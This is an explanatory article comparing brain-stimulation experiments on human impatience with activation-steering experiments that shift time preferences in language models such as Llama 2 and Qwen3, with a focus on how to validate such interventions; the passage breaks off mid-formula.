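# What brain experiments on human impatience teach about validating the steering of AI preferences

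## Impatience, brain stimulation and activation steering

An intertemporal choice is a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger reward later, such as 70 dollars today or 100 dollars in a month. People face such choices when they save, diet or try to quit smoking, and they differ widely in how much they will give up to avoid waiting. For more than fifteen years, neuroscientists have tried to shift these choices by stimulating particular brain regions. Researchers now try something similar with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In a technique called activation steering, they add a set of numbers to a model's internal state while it runs and check whether its answers become more or less patient. They have to infer what they changed inside the model from how it then behaves, and neuroscientists have already encountered many of the ways that inference goes wrong.

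### The discount rate

Delay discounting is the fall in a reward's value to the chooser as its delay grows, and impatience is steep discounting. Many animal species discount delayed rewards, and the best established description of how they do it is a hyperbola, according to Moro, Saccenti and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Correlates of Delay Discounting in the Light of Brain Imaging*:

V = A / (1 + kD)

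Here A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, and V is what the delayed reward is worth to the chooser now. The discount rate, k, sets how steeply that value falls as the delay grows. With delays in days, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, put k at about 0.013 for ordinary human participants and below 0.005 for the language models they tested. At k = 0.013, the bottom of the fraction for a 30-day delay is 1 + 0.39, so 100 dollars in 30 days is worth about 72 dollars now. At k = 0.005, it is 1 + 0.15, and the same reward is worth about 87 dollars. If offered 80 dollars now instead, a chooser with k = 0.013 would take it, while one with k = 0.005 would wait for the 100.

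If the immediate offer were 72 dollars, the first chooser would have no reason to favour either option. This is an indifference point, a combination of amounts and delays at which the chooser takes each option equally often. Researchers estimate k by finding several such points or by fitting the curve to a long run of choices. A real chooser who values the later reward more will still sometimes take the sooner one. This inconsistency is called choice noise.

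*Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999) compared 56 heroin users with 60 people of similar age, who chose between 11 to 80 dollars at once and 25 to 85 dollars after a week to six months. The users' discount rates (k) were on average twice as high. Doubling k from 0.013 to 0.026 reduces the present value of the 100 dollars in the example to about 56 dollars. Steep discounting also accompanies depression, schizophrenia and binge eating, while people with anorexia may discount too little. This is largely why psychiatrists would like to be able to increase or decrease discounting.

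The word "rate" obscures the fact that the hyperbola falls fastest at the start. As a result, a person's choice can reverse when both rewards are delayed by the same amount. The person with k = 0.013 prefers 80 dollars now to 100 dollars in 30 days. If both rewards are delayed by another 60 days, the 80 dollars are worth about 45 today and the 100 dollars about 46, so the same person prefers to wait. An exponential curve, which removes the same proportion of the value every day, never produces such a reversal. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that whether the hyperbola describes language models at all is an open question. Until someone shows a good fit, a model's k is only a summary of its answers to one set of questions.

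### What brain scans left open

Researchers first looked for patience in the brain by scanning people as they made choices. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. Two early studies led to rival theories. Samuel McClure and colleagues proposed two competing systems. In the version that clinical researchers took up, the striatum (a structure deep in the brain) and parts of the cortex near the midline drive choices of the immediate reward, while regions at the side of the frontal lobe and in the parietal lobe drive choices of the later one. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher proposed a single system, including the striatum, that computes how much any reward is worth to the person, whether it comes now or later.

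Each theory needs a different comparison to test it. If there are two systems, brain activity should differ predictably between choices of the sooner reward and choices of the later one. If there is one system, its activity should rise and fall with subjective value, the V of the formula. In *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026) tested which comparison gives consistent results across studies. They gathered 80 fMRI studies with 3,235 participants and calculated, for each point in the brain, the share of relevant studies that reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres.

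Results for subjective value were more consistent across studies than results from comparing choices. Of the 24 studies that looked for subjective value, 15 had a peak at the same place in the striatum. For choosing the sooner reward, the only cluster was a tiny one in the upper frontal lobe, on which 4 of 14 studies agreed. For choosing the later reward, the largest cluster was in the motor cortex, which controls movement, probably because most of the studies behind it had told participants to press with the middle finger to wait and with the index finger to take the sooner reward. Lakhani and colleagues also came across 20 published studies that found no extra activity during sooner choices and 15 that found none during later choices, compared with 2 null results for subjective value.

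Kable co-wrote the meta-analysis, and this result supports his single-system theory. However, the team registered its plan in advance, published its coordinates, and got similar results both with a second statistical method and with all the clinical groups left out. An earlier meta-analysis had found every type of comparison adequate, but it had only 3 to 13 experiments for each. A weaker objection still holds, because the method uses only the peaks that studies report and would miss a faint difference between patient and impatient choices that was present everywhere but rarely large enough to report.

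Even a perfectly repeatable scan would not show that a region causes patience. Moro and colleagues cite one experiment in which activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), on the upper side of the frontal lobe, fell as the delay grew, and another in which part of the same region was more active when people chose to wait. The region might hold back an impulse. But it might equally keep the numbers in working memory, or respond to the effort of a hard decision, since Lakhani and colleagues found that frontal regions outside the value network were more active when the two options were close in value. Because such activity can be a by-product of choosing, researchers have to alter the region's activity and see whether people's choices change to tell whether it causes patience.

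### Lesions, magnetic pulses and weak currents

The oldest way to do this is a lesion study, which compares people who have damage to part of the brain, usually from a stroke or an injury, with people who do not. If damage to a region goes with the loss of an ability, the region was probably necessary for it and not merely active alongside it. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) describes this advantage over scanning. Lesions can make people discount either more or less steeply. *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage* (Sellitto, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex under the side of the brain, discounted less than both healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere. In *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward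 valuation and future thinking*, 12 patients with damage low on the inner side of the frontal lobe discounted more steeply than 41 healthy controls. Lesion studies are hard to interpret, though, because damage from a stroke can cross the borders between regions, the brain reorganises itself afterwards, and researchers seldom know how patient a person was before the damage.

Stimulation lets the experimenter choose where and when to alter brain activity. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head carries a very short burst of current. The burst creates a changing magnetic field, which passes through skin and bone without weakening and induces an electric field in the tissue below. Where that electric field is strong enough, neurons fire. In the consensus paper *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the brain*, Siebner, Funke and colleagues (2022) conclude that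 firing probably begins at the ends of axons, the fibres that carry signals from one neuron to the next, and that the pulse excites both neurons that activate others and neurons that suppress them. The excitation then spreads along axons to connected regions. The effects of a long train of pulses can outlast the stimulation. One pulse per second or fewer tends to leave the region less excitable for a while, and five or more per second tend to leave it more excitable. An experimenter who thinks the DLPFC supports patience can therefore use slow pulses to make it less excitable and test whether discounting becomes steeper.

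Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) is gentler and cheaper than TMS. Two or more electrodes on the scalp pass a constant current, typically of 1 to 2 milliamperes. According to *The Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, a review of its use in patients with mild cognitive impairment, this current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it changes how readily they fire in response to their ordinary input. Neurons under the positive electrode (anodal stimulation) become more excitable, and those under the negative one (cathodal stimulation) less so, at least in the textbook account. The current also spreads more widely than the effect of a TMS coil, and its path depends on the size of the electrodes and where the second one is placed.

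Neither tool can reach every part of the brain. The striatum, where scan results are most consistent, lies too deep for a TMS coil to stimulate efficiently, and pulses over the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, make the facial muscles contract painfully. Moro and colleagues suspect that researchers have studied the DLPFC so much partly because it is easy to reach. If so, the stimulation experiments, whose results conflict, may seem to single out the DLPFC partly because other regions were tested less.

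A person undergoing TMS hears a loud click, feels a tap on the scalp, and may expect to become more or less impulsive. Sham stimulation is a fake version meant to feel like the real one. For TMS, experimenters tilt the coil away from the head, or use a magnetically shielded coil and add a mild electric shock to the skin. Duecker and Sack (2015), in *Rethinking the role of sham TMS*, point out that comparing real and sham stimulation can control for the click and the expectation but cannot show that the region under the coil was the one that mattered. To show that, the experimenter also has to stimulate another region. In sham tDCS, the device raises the current, usually over about half a minute, and soon lowers it again, so the person feels the initial tingling but then receives little or no current. Ljubisavljevic, Basha and colleagues (2026), in *Sham tDCS controls*, doubt that this always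 works. Participants can often tell whether the current is on when experimenters ask during the session rather than at the end.

### Steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update, then adds the update to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it at a given layer and token are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studies Llama 2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

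Many concepts, among them sentiment and the tendency to refuse a request, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of activations. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream during a run in order to change behaviour. In the most common recipe, contrastive activation addition, it is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of text. One of the questions in Braun's data offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, with the later reward as option A and the sooner one as option B. Braun runs the model on the question twice, once with the answer B already filled in and once with A, records the residual stream at the answer letter in layer 13, and subtracts the second record from the first. The average of such differences over 250 questions is the steering vector s:

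s = (mean activation with the sooner answer) − (mean activation with the later answer)

Subtraction removes what the two texts have in common, such as the wording of the question and the sums of money, but keeps every consistent difference, including unwanted ones. If the sooner option were always labeled B, the vector would encode the letter as well as the impatience, much as the scans picked up the use of the middle finger as well as the decision to wait.

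To steer the model, the researcher runs it on a new question and adds αs to the activation at the chosen layer. The multiplier α is the steering strength, which corresponds to the dose in brain stimulation. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for the sooner answers and (1, 3) for the later ones. Then s is the difference, (3, −2). Steering with α = 2 adds (6, −4) to the activation and should make the model favour the sooner reward, while α = −2 subtracts the same amount and should make it favour the later one. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

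Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their vector from looser material. They gave Qwen3-32B questions about plans and priorities, each paired once with a short-term answer ("What we can deliver in the next 30 days") and once with a long-term one ("What position we want in 10 years"). They averaged the activations over all the answer tokens and subtracted the short-term mean from the long-term mean, so a positive α in their work points towards patience. They also rescaled the vector to a length of one before multiplying it by α. Values of α from different papers therefore can't be compared unless the reader knows which way each vector points and how long it is. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, and that their vector may partly reflect those differences.

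### The claim and its precedent

Mráz and Shenk then measured shifts in choices about money, and conclude that a model's intertemporal preferences are "measurable and steerable". Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who steered a smaller model of the same family, call their own evidence suggestive. Braun, who examined 36 kinds of behaviour, stresses that the same vector can work on one prompt, do nothing on another and have the opposite effect on a third. The claim to test is that a steering vector reliably controls a model's preference, meaning a pattern of choice that persists when the same trade-off is posed in different ways. A model that switches from the later reward to the sooner one under a single wording may have changed only its answer to that question.

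Brain stimulation is a useful precedent for activation steering because both rely on the same reasoning. A researcher intervenes on one part of a complex system, sees behaviour change, and infers that the part governs the behaviour. Rios-Sialer and colleagues make this comparison when they ask whether time preference in a model is localised and open to intervention, as it appears to be in people. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that people who interpret artificial networks should learn from the methods and mistakes of neuroscience. Most of the differences between the two systems make the model easier to test. It can't hear the click of a stimulator, researchers can inspect its activations, and they can run the identical prompt with and without the steering vector, which no one can do with a person. But the altered residual stream feeds every later layer, much as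 the effects of a magnetic pulse spread to regions connected with its target. A shift towards the sooner reward can also still come from the vector making the model more likely to answer "B", if that is the sooner reward's label.

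## Experiments that tested which brain regions cause patience

### Two null results and the self-control theory

Most later work on patience and the DLPFC starts from one short experiment, which Figner, Knoch and colleagues reported in *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice* (2010). They used slow repetitive TMS to suppress activity in the side of the frontal lobe. Participants received pulses on the left, pulses on the right, or a sham, and then made choices such as 20 dollars today or 30 dollars in two weeks. The left group took the immediate money more often than either of the other groups, according to Live Science's *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain*. Moro and colleagues list 18 people in the left group and 19 in the right.

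This result alone could mean, for example, that the pulses made delayed rewards worth less to people or made it harder to weigh an amount against a delay. Figner and colleagues therefore added two tests. In one, participants chose between two delayed rewards, such as 20 dollars in two weeks or 30 dollars in four. In the other, they rated how attractive they found single rewards. There were 12 of these, taken from the same set of choices, according to *Impulsive delayed reward discounting as a genetically-influenced target for drug abuse prevention*. Stimulation changed neither the choices between two delayed rewards nor the ratings.

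These two null results are the basis of the self-control theory. If the pulses had lowered the value of delayed rewards, people should have rated those rewards lower. If the pulses had impaired people's ability to weigh amounts against delays, choices between two delayed rewards should have shifted too. The pulses changed behavior only when people had to choose and could have money at once. People seemed to value the later reward as much as before, yet take the immediate one. Figner and colleagues concluded that the left lateral prefrontal cortex helps people resist an immediate temptation but does not determine what the rewards are worth.

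A null result supports this argument only if the test could have detected the effect, and the hyperbola suggests that these tests were not very sensitive. If the pulses had doubled k from 0.013 to 0.026, the present value of 30 dollars in two weeks would have fallen from about 25 dollars to 22, and its advantage over 20 dollars today would have shrunk from 27 percent to 10 percent. In the choice between 20 dollars in two weeks and 30 dollars in four, the advantage of the later reward would have shrunk from 30 percent to 18 percent. A general rise in impatience would thus have affected the delayed-only choices about two thirds as much, and a test on a group of 18 could easily miss that smaller effect. A drop from 25 dollars to 22 might not show in ratings of attractiveness either. The ratings also leave out anything that happens only while people compare two options. *Activity in dlPFC and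 its effective connectivity to vmPFC* (Hare, Hakimi and Rangel, 2014) argues from brain scans that the DLPFC acts on value signals during such comparisons.

### Conflicting results from the right side

Essex (2011), a dissertation whose results on patience appeared as a journal article the next year, found an effect on the right side of the brain, where Figner and colleagues had found none. Essex used repetitive TMS to disrupt either the DLPFC or the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain, before people made choices about money. Disrupting either region on the right side led people to choose more of the options that were better immediately but worse in the long term, with losses as well as gains. Stimulating the DLPFC shifted preferences regardless of how the two options compared in value, while the effect of parietal stimulation depended on that comparison.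 Essex concluded that the DLPFC helps to value the options and the parietal cortex supplies the control, which is nearly the opposite of what Figner and colleagues concluded.

In a second experiment, Essex disrupted either the left or the right DLPFC, and people became more willing to choose riskier options with larger possible gains. The region therefore affects more than choices about delay, so if someone takes more immediate rewards after such stimulation, the cause could be a broader change in how they weigh gains.

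Cho and colleagues stimulated the right DLPFC in two very small experiments, with 7 people in 2010 and 8 in 2012, and people became more patient in both. They used continuous theta-burst stimulation, which delivers about five small clusters of pulses a second for less than a minute. In 2012 they also measured blood flow, which the stimulation disrupted under the coil and further forward in the right frontal lobe.

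Whether this contradicts the other experiments depends on whether theta-burst stimulation suppresses or excites the cortex. Most researchers treat the continuous form as suppressing activity, although its pulses are fast. If they are right, suppressing the right DLPFC made people more patient in Cho's experiments, less patient in Essex's and no different in Figner's. Moro and colleagues, however, classify continuous theta-burst stimulation as exciting the cortex. In that case, Cho's participants became more patient because the region was more active, as the self-control theory would predict if it also applied to the right side. Chance is another serious possible explanation for Cho's results, since there were only 7 or 8 participants.

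### Large and small sums

Ballard, Aydogan and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect*, tested the self-control theory in a different way. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, a pattern called the magnitude effect. The average participant was roughly indifferent between 20 dollars now and 24 dollars in two weeks, which implies a k of about 0.014. But participants overwhelmingly preferred 2,400 dollars in two weeks to 2,000 dollars now, although a fixed k would make the average participant indifferent between those too.

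One explanation is that people take a large sum as a sign that the decision is important, so they exert more self-control. In that case, disrupting the DLPFC should make them more impatient mainly about large sums. Another explanation is that the difference between 2,000 and 2,400 dollars feels proportionally bigger than the difference between 20 and 24. Ballard and colleagues reasoned that, if so, TMS over a region that does not compute value should affect choices about large and small sums equally.

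They recruited 30 people and analysed data from 27, of whom 15 had stimulation on the left and 12 on the right. Each had a real session and a sham session, 20 minutes apart. In the real session, the experimenters gave 900 pulses over 15 minutes at 120 percent of motor threshold, the strength of the weakest pulse that consistently makes a finger twitch. In the sham session, they flipped the coil so that it pointed away from the head. Participants then made 20 hypothetical choices about sums of around 20 dollars and another 20 about sums of around 2,000 dollars. The later reward exceeded the sooner one by up to 50 percent for the small sums but by at most 5 percent for the large sums, to keep the choices about large sums from being too easy.

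TMS shrank the magnitude effect in 26 of the 27 people. Their choices did not become noisier, and if anything fitted each person's estimated discount rate better than before. The results did not differ between the left and right sides, though groups of 15 and 12 are too small to rule out a difference. For small sums, the main analysis showed no significant increase in impatience. This fits the idea that the DLPFC contributes self-control when a decision matters, but it fits less well with the original experiment, in which TMS shifted choices about 20 or 30 dollars. Ballard and colleagues acknowledge the failure to replicate, and add that an analysis closer to the earlier one showed a small effect.

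Ballard and colleagues also did not record which session came first for each person, so they could not check whether the effects of real pulses lingered into the sham session or whether practice changed the answers. However, they got the same result when they used choices made online two days earlier as the baseline. In one sentence, they describe people as less likely to take the sooner reward after stimulation, the reverse of what the rest of the paper implies. This is probably a slip, and the data are public, so readers can check.

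If suppressing the DLPFC makes people impatient, exciting it should make them patient, but here too the results differ. Yang, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of intermittent theta burst stimulation*, stimulated the left DLPFC of healthy men with short trains of bursts separated by pauses, a pattern meant to excite the cortex. They found no significant change in impulsivity compared with sham. In a study by Sheffer and colleagues (2013), which Moro and colleagues review, fast TMS over the left DLPFC made 47 smokers more patient in on-screen choices about money. The smokers did not smoke fewer cigarettes a day, which matters for anyone who hopes to treat addiction this way.

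### The temporo-parietal junction

All of these experiments are based on the idea that the frontal lobe produces patience by restraining an impulse. Alexander Soutschek and colleagues proposed another source of patience, the temporo-parietal junction (TPJ), a region above and behind the ear that helps people take another person's point of view. They argued that choosing to wait depends partly on taking the point of view of one's future self.

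*Thinking about others and the future* summarises two experiments, reported in 2016, in which people chose more immediate rewards after transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) disrupted their right temporoparietal junction (TPJ). They also did worse at setting aside their own viewpoint when a task required them to see a scene as someone else would, and those with a stronger bias towards their own viewpoint tended to be more impatient. Moro and colleagues list 22 and 20 people who received stimulation of the right TPJ, and 21 who received the same kind of stimulation over the left somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. Discounting did not change in those 21 people, which is better evidence for the TPJ's role than a comparison with sham stimulation alone.

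Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues, in *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020), repeated the test with 60 people inside a scanner. As before, one group received continuous theta-burst stimulation over the right TPJ and the other received it over the vertex, the top of the head. This time, every participant also did the tasks before stimulation, so the researchers could compare changes as well as final scores. Participants chose between 10 Swiss francs today and 10 to 20 francs after 1 to 180 days.

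The result depends on the formula used to describe people's choices. With the ordinary hyperbola, stimulation had no significant effect. Soutschek and colleagues found that a generalised version fitted the choices better. It has a second number besides k, called s, which mostly governs how far value falls at long delays. Stimulating the TPJ left k unchanged in this version too, but it raised s more than stimulating the vertex did. It also reduced the area under the whole discounting curve, which depends on both numbers and is smaller for more impatient people. The team used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction, on the grounds that they were replicating an earlier finding. The p-value for s was 0.04. Two-tailed tests would have given p-values of about 0.07 for s and just under 0.05 for the area under the curve. Choice noise did not increase, and people found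 the stimulation no more unpleasant over the TPJ than over the vertex.

In a second task, participants judged whether events such as "my wedding" or "first man on Mars" lay in the past or the future, as seen from either the present or eight years in the future. Compared with the vertex group, people who had received TPJ stimulation were slower to judge future events relative to past ones. This was partly because the vertex group got faster at judging future events with practice, and the TPJ group alone showed no significant change. Participants who slowed down more on future events also tended to become more impatient about long delays, but the correlation was only 0.17.

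The scans suggest how the effect might arise. Before stimulation, the coupling between activity in the TPJ and in the striatum varied with how much the delayed reward was worth to the person. After TPJ stimulation, it varied less with that value. Soutschek and colleagues take this to mean that the TPJ helps the striatum represent the value of future rewards. The behavioural evidence is modest, but this experiment also provided some evidence of a change inside the brain, whereas most of the DLPFC experiments measured only choices.

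### Weak currents

tDCS experiments are more numerous, and most of them also target the DLPFC. The table in Moro and colleagues' review includes 12 comparisons with the positive electrode over the left DLPFC, and in 8 of them people became more patient. With the positive electrode over the right DLPFC, the count is 2 out of 7. That looks like support for a special role of the left side. But the groups had between 13 and 39 people, some of them patients with bulimia, cocaine addiction or Parkinson's disease, and a count of this kind gives a weak study the same weight as a strong one.

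He, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Anodal Stimulation of the Left DLPFC Increases IGT Scores*, ran one of the cleaner comparisons. They placed one positive electrode over the DLPFC and four negative ones in a ring around it, which confines the current better than two large pads. With the electrodes on the left, 22 men who received 1.5 milliamperes for 20 minutes ended with a mean k of 0.01, compared with 0.07 for 19 men who received sham stimulation. At those rates, 100 yuan in 120 days would be worth about 45 yuan now to the first group and 11 to the second. In a separate sample of 49 men, the same current on the right had no effect on k.

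A gap of this size is surprising for such a weak current. He, Chen and colleagues did not measure k before the stimulation, so some of the gap may have been there already. The current also improved performance in a card game in which the decks with the biggest immediate wins lose money over time. The men with left-sided stimulation learned faster, and when 20 of the men came back and swapped conditions, scores were again higher with the real current. Better learning or closer attention might explain both the gap in k and the higher scores.

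Many of the other experiments put a positive electrode on one side of the forehead and a negative electrode on the other. *Modulating Activity in the Prefrontal Cortex Changes Intertemporal Choice for Loss* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested both arrangements and a sham on 60 people choosing between losses. According to Moro and colleagues' table, only the arrangement with the positive electrode on the left reduced discounting. Both arrangements reduced it in two other studies in the table, one of them on people with bulimia.

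The same thing happened further down the frontal lobe. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over the orbitofrontal cortex reduces delay discounting*, Moro, Saccenti and colleagues (2023) put electrodes on the left and right of the forehead to reach the orbitofrontal cortex. Each of the 42 participants had a real and a sham session at least a week apart. The current ran from left to right for half of them and from right to left for the others. Discounting fell in both groups, and the direction made no significant difference. If the positive electrode excites and the negative one suppresses, reversing them should change the effect, unless either side can produce it on its own. Their simulation also showed that the current inevitably reached the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, so the orbitofrontal cortex may not be responsible for the effect.

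A newer variant uses alternating current, which reverses direction several times a second and is meant to bring brain rhythms into or out of step. In *Frontoparietal theta stimulation causally links working memory with impulsive decision making*, Kapetaniou, Vural and Soutschek (2025) applied it at 5 cycles per second to the left DLPFC and left parietal cortex of 30 people. When the two currents were out of step, people chose the later reward less often than under sham, and their k was about 22 percent higher. The statistical support was slight, as the Bayes factor of 1.3 means the data were only 1.3 times as likely if there was an effect as if there was none.

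In-step stimulation improved working memory but had no effect on patience, while out-of-step stimulation reduced patience but had no effect on working memory. These results fit poorly with the study's title, which attributes the effect on patience to working memory. In *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel* (2026), alternating current over the DLPFC at a faster rhythm changed how people thought about past and future events but did not change their discounting.

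Put side by side, the stimulation experiments disagree most about the right DLPFC:

| Study | Region | Protocol | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figner and colleagues | Left lateral prefrontal cortex | Slow TMS | 18 | More immediate choices |
| Figner and colleagues | Right lateral prefrontal cortex | Slow TMS | 19 | No change |
| Essex | Right DLPFC or right posterior parietal cortex | Slow TMS | 16 | More immediate choices |
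| Cho and colleagues, 2010 and 2012 | Right DLPFC | Continuous theta-burst TMS | 7 and 8 | Less discounting |
| Ballard and colleagues | Left or right DLPFC | Slow TMS, 120% of motor threshold | 15 and 12 | Smaller magnitude effect; no significant change for small sums |
| Yang and colleagues | Left DLPFC | Intermittent theta-burst TMS | 23 | No change |
| Sheffer and colleagues, 2013 | Left DLPFC | Fast TMS | 47 smokers | Less discounting |
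| Soutschek and colleagues, 2016 | Right TPJ | Continuous theta-burst TMS | 22 and 20 | More discounting |
| Soutschek and colleagues, 2016 | Left somatosensory cortex | Continuous theta-burst TMS | 21 | No change |
| Soutschek and colleagues, 2020 | Right TPJ, compared with vertex | Continuous theta-burst TMS | 60 in all | More discounting at long delays; k unchanged |
| He, Chen and colleagues | Left DLPFC | tDCS, positive electrode, 1.5 mA | 41 with sham group | Less discounting |
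| He, Chen and colleagues | Right DLPFC | tDCS, positive electrode, 1.5 mA | 49 with sham group | No change |
| Moro and colleagues | Orbitofrontal cortex | tDCS in either direction, 2 mA | 42 | Less discounting |
| Kapetaniou and colleagues | Left DLPFC and left parietal cortex | Alternating current, 1.5 mA | 30 | More discounting when out of step |

Several of these sample sizes come from the review by Moro and colleagues, but it isn't reliable on the direction of effects. Its table lists right-sided stimulation in Essex's experiment as reducing discounting, whereas Essex's abstract reports more choices of the immediate option. The review also contradicts itself on slow stimulation of the left DLPFC, which lowers discount rates in the text but raises them in the table. The table gives the intensity in both Figner's and Essex's experiments as 54 percent of motor threshold, much weaker than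 the 80 to 120 percent it gives for all the other TMS studies. That number may be a percentage of the stimulator's maximum output instead. A meta-analysis based on this table would carry these errors into its result.

### Patients with frontal damage

Lesions provide evidence about regions that are hard to reach with stimulation, especially the orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner side of the frontal lobe. In 2010, Sellitto, Ciaramelli and di Pellegrino found that patients with damage to the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex discounted future rewards more steeply. In 2016, Peters and D'Esposito found steeper discounting in nine patients with similar damage than in 19 healthy people of similar age and education.

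*The drift diffusion model as the choice rule* describes the task that Peters and D'Esposito used. Each person made 224 choices, many more than is feasible in most studies of patients. The sooner reward was 10 dollars, available immediately in half of the choices and after 30 days in the other half. Figner and colleagues relied on the same contrast between choices with an immediate reward and choices with only delayed rewards.

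The 12 patients with ventromedial damage in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking*, described earlier as steep discounters, also showed no magnitude effect, meaning they were as impatient about large sums as about small ones. Ballard and colleagues had reduced the magnitude effect with pulses over the DLPFC and interpreted this as a loss of self-control. But these patients lacked the effect and had damage in a different region, one usually associated with value. The magnitude effect may need both regions, or the pulses may have spread from the DLPFC to the ventromedial region. Either way, the loss of the magnitude effect isn't enough to show that self-control has failed.

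These patients, like healthy people, still became more patient when the experimenters asked them to imagine a personal event happening when the later reward would arrive. So the damage had not fixed their discount rate at a high value, and they could still use thoughts about the future when prompted.

Ventromedial damage probably impairs more than patience. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reviews studies in which ventromedial patients played the same kind of card game that He, Chen and colleagues used. The patients kept choosing the decks that win more at first but lose more overall, apparently because they went by the most recent outcomes. The game doesn't involve waiting weeks for money.

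Other lesion studies have not found steeper discounting. Fellows and Farah reported in 2005 that ventromedial damage affected how people framed their future but not how they discounted rewards. Moro and colleagues note that several combinations of frontal injury leave discounting largely unchanged. The results may differ between studies because the exact location of the damage differed.

*Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence* (2025) tested this more directly, by mapping which damaged spots were associated with impatience in 33 patients with injuries to the inner frontal lobe. No spot passed the statistical threshold the team had set. When they relaxed it and dropped the correction for testing many locations, three tiny clusters appeared, two in the ventromedial region and one in the lowest part of the striatum. These locations would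 be expected from the scanning studies of value, but without the correction some clusters would probably appear by chance.

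## Experiments that steered time preference in language models

One of the first attempts to steer impatience came in 2024, when Nina Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition and tested it on seven behaviours in two Llama 2 chat models. One of the seven was "myopic reward", or impatience. According to Braun, multiple-choice tests and answers graded by GPT-4 both showed meaningful effects, though their size differed between behaviours. Tan and colleagues then applied the method to many more behaviours and found that its effects were unreliable across prompts, a problem Braun went on to study. The unreliability arose partly because the models favoured particular answer letters, even when the researchers had balanced the letters in the training data.

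Time preference was the main subject of two 2026 studies, one by Mráz and Shenk and the other by Rios-Sialer and colleagues. The studies are not fully independent, because Justin Shenk co-wrote both and Avigya Paudel, a co-author of the second, helped prepare the data for the first.

### Short-term and long-term answers in Qwen3-32B

Mráz and Shenk built their steering vector from 400 questions whose answers contain explicit time expressions, and kept another 100 such questions for testing. A further 300 test questions offer the same choice between a short-term and a long-term answer, but without time words. For example, when a system fails, one answer prioritizes containing the damage and the other prioritizes redesigning the system so that the failure does not recur.

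Before steering, Mráz and Shenk checked whether the vector could be used to distinguish the two kinds of answer. They classified each answer by how far its activation lay along the vector. At the best layer, this method correctly classified 96 percent of the held-out answers with time words and 77 percent of those without. The drop suggests that the vector partly encodes the time words themselves. They take these scores only as evidence that the model's activations contain the distinction, and rely on steering to show that it affects behaviour.

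In the steering test, the model had to pick one of two answers to each question, listed in random order. Mráz and Shenk switched off its thinking mode, so it answered without first writing out its reasoning. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model then generated, one layer at a time. They tried seven layers between the 24th and the 48th of the model's 64, with steering strengths (α) from −128 to 128. At layer 44, the unsteered model chose the long-term answer on 76.8 percent of the held-out questions with time words. That share fell to 33.7 percent at α = −128 and rose to 93.1 percent at α = 128. Random vectors of the same length changed it by at most 5.6 percentage points at any layer.

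In these runs the model always produced its most probable next token. When Mráz and Shenk let it sample tokens at random instead, with five answers per question, the three shares were 40.6, 74.3 and 91.4 percent. These figures leave out answers that their software could not assign to either option, which made up 6.6 percent of the unsteered total but 12.2 percent at α = 128. The excluded answers cannot explain the whole rise, because even if all of them had been short-term under positive steering and long-term without steering, the long-term share would still have risen from about 76 to 80 percent. That rise would be much smaller than the 17 points reported.

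Steering also had its largest effect at layer 44, where the gap between the strongest negative and positive effects was 59 points, compared with 24 to 38 points at the other six layers. Mráz and Shenk call their choice of layers exploratory and do not claim that any layer is special. Someone who picks a layer in advance should expect an effect closer to those at the other six.

Mráz and Shenk also measured the average log-probability per token of the long-term answer minus that of the short-term answer. Steering moved this difference slightly more at layer 48 (0.82) than at layer 44 (0.81), yet the gap in actual choices at layer 48 was only 26 points. A change in log-probability is therefore a poor guide to how many choices will change. This matters for the study of the smaller model because its main steering result is a change in log-probability.

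### Choices about money

The next test was harder because it used offers of money, while Mráz and Shenk had built the vector from statements about plans and priorities. In each prompt, a user asks whether to take one sum now or another after a delay, so strictly speaking the test measures the model's advice to someone else. The sooner sum ranged from 30 to 800 dollars, the later sum was between 1 and 100 times the sooner one, and the delay ran from an hour to ten years. This made 768 questions for each steering strength at each layer.

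Mráz and Shenk summarised the answers with an indifference multiplier, which is how many times larger the later reward must be for the model to favour neither option. If the multiplier for a one-year delay is 2, then 100 dollars now and 200 dollars in a year come out as equally good. To estimate it, they worked out how much of the range of ratios, on a logarithmic scale, led the model to recommend the money now. Because the ratios run from 1 to 100, their formula simplifies to:

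m = 100^A

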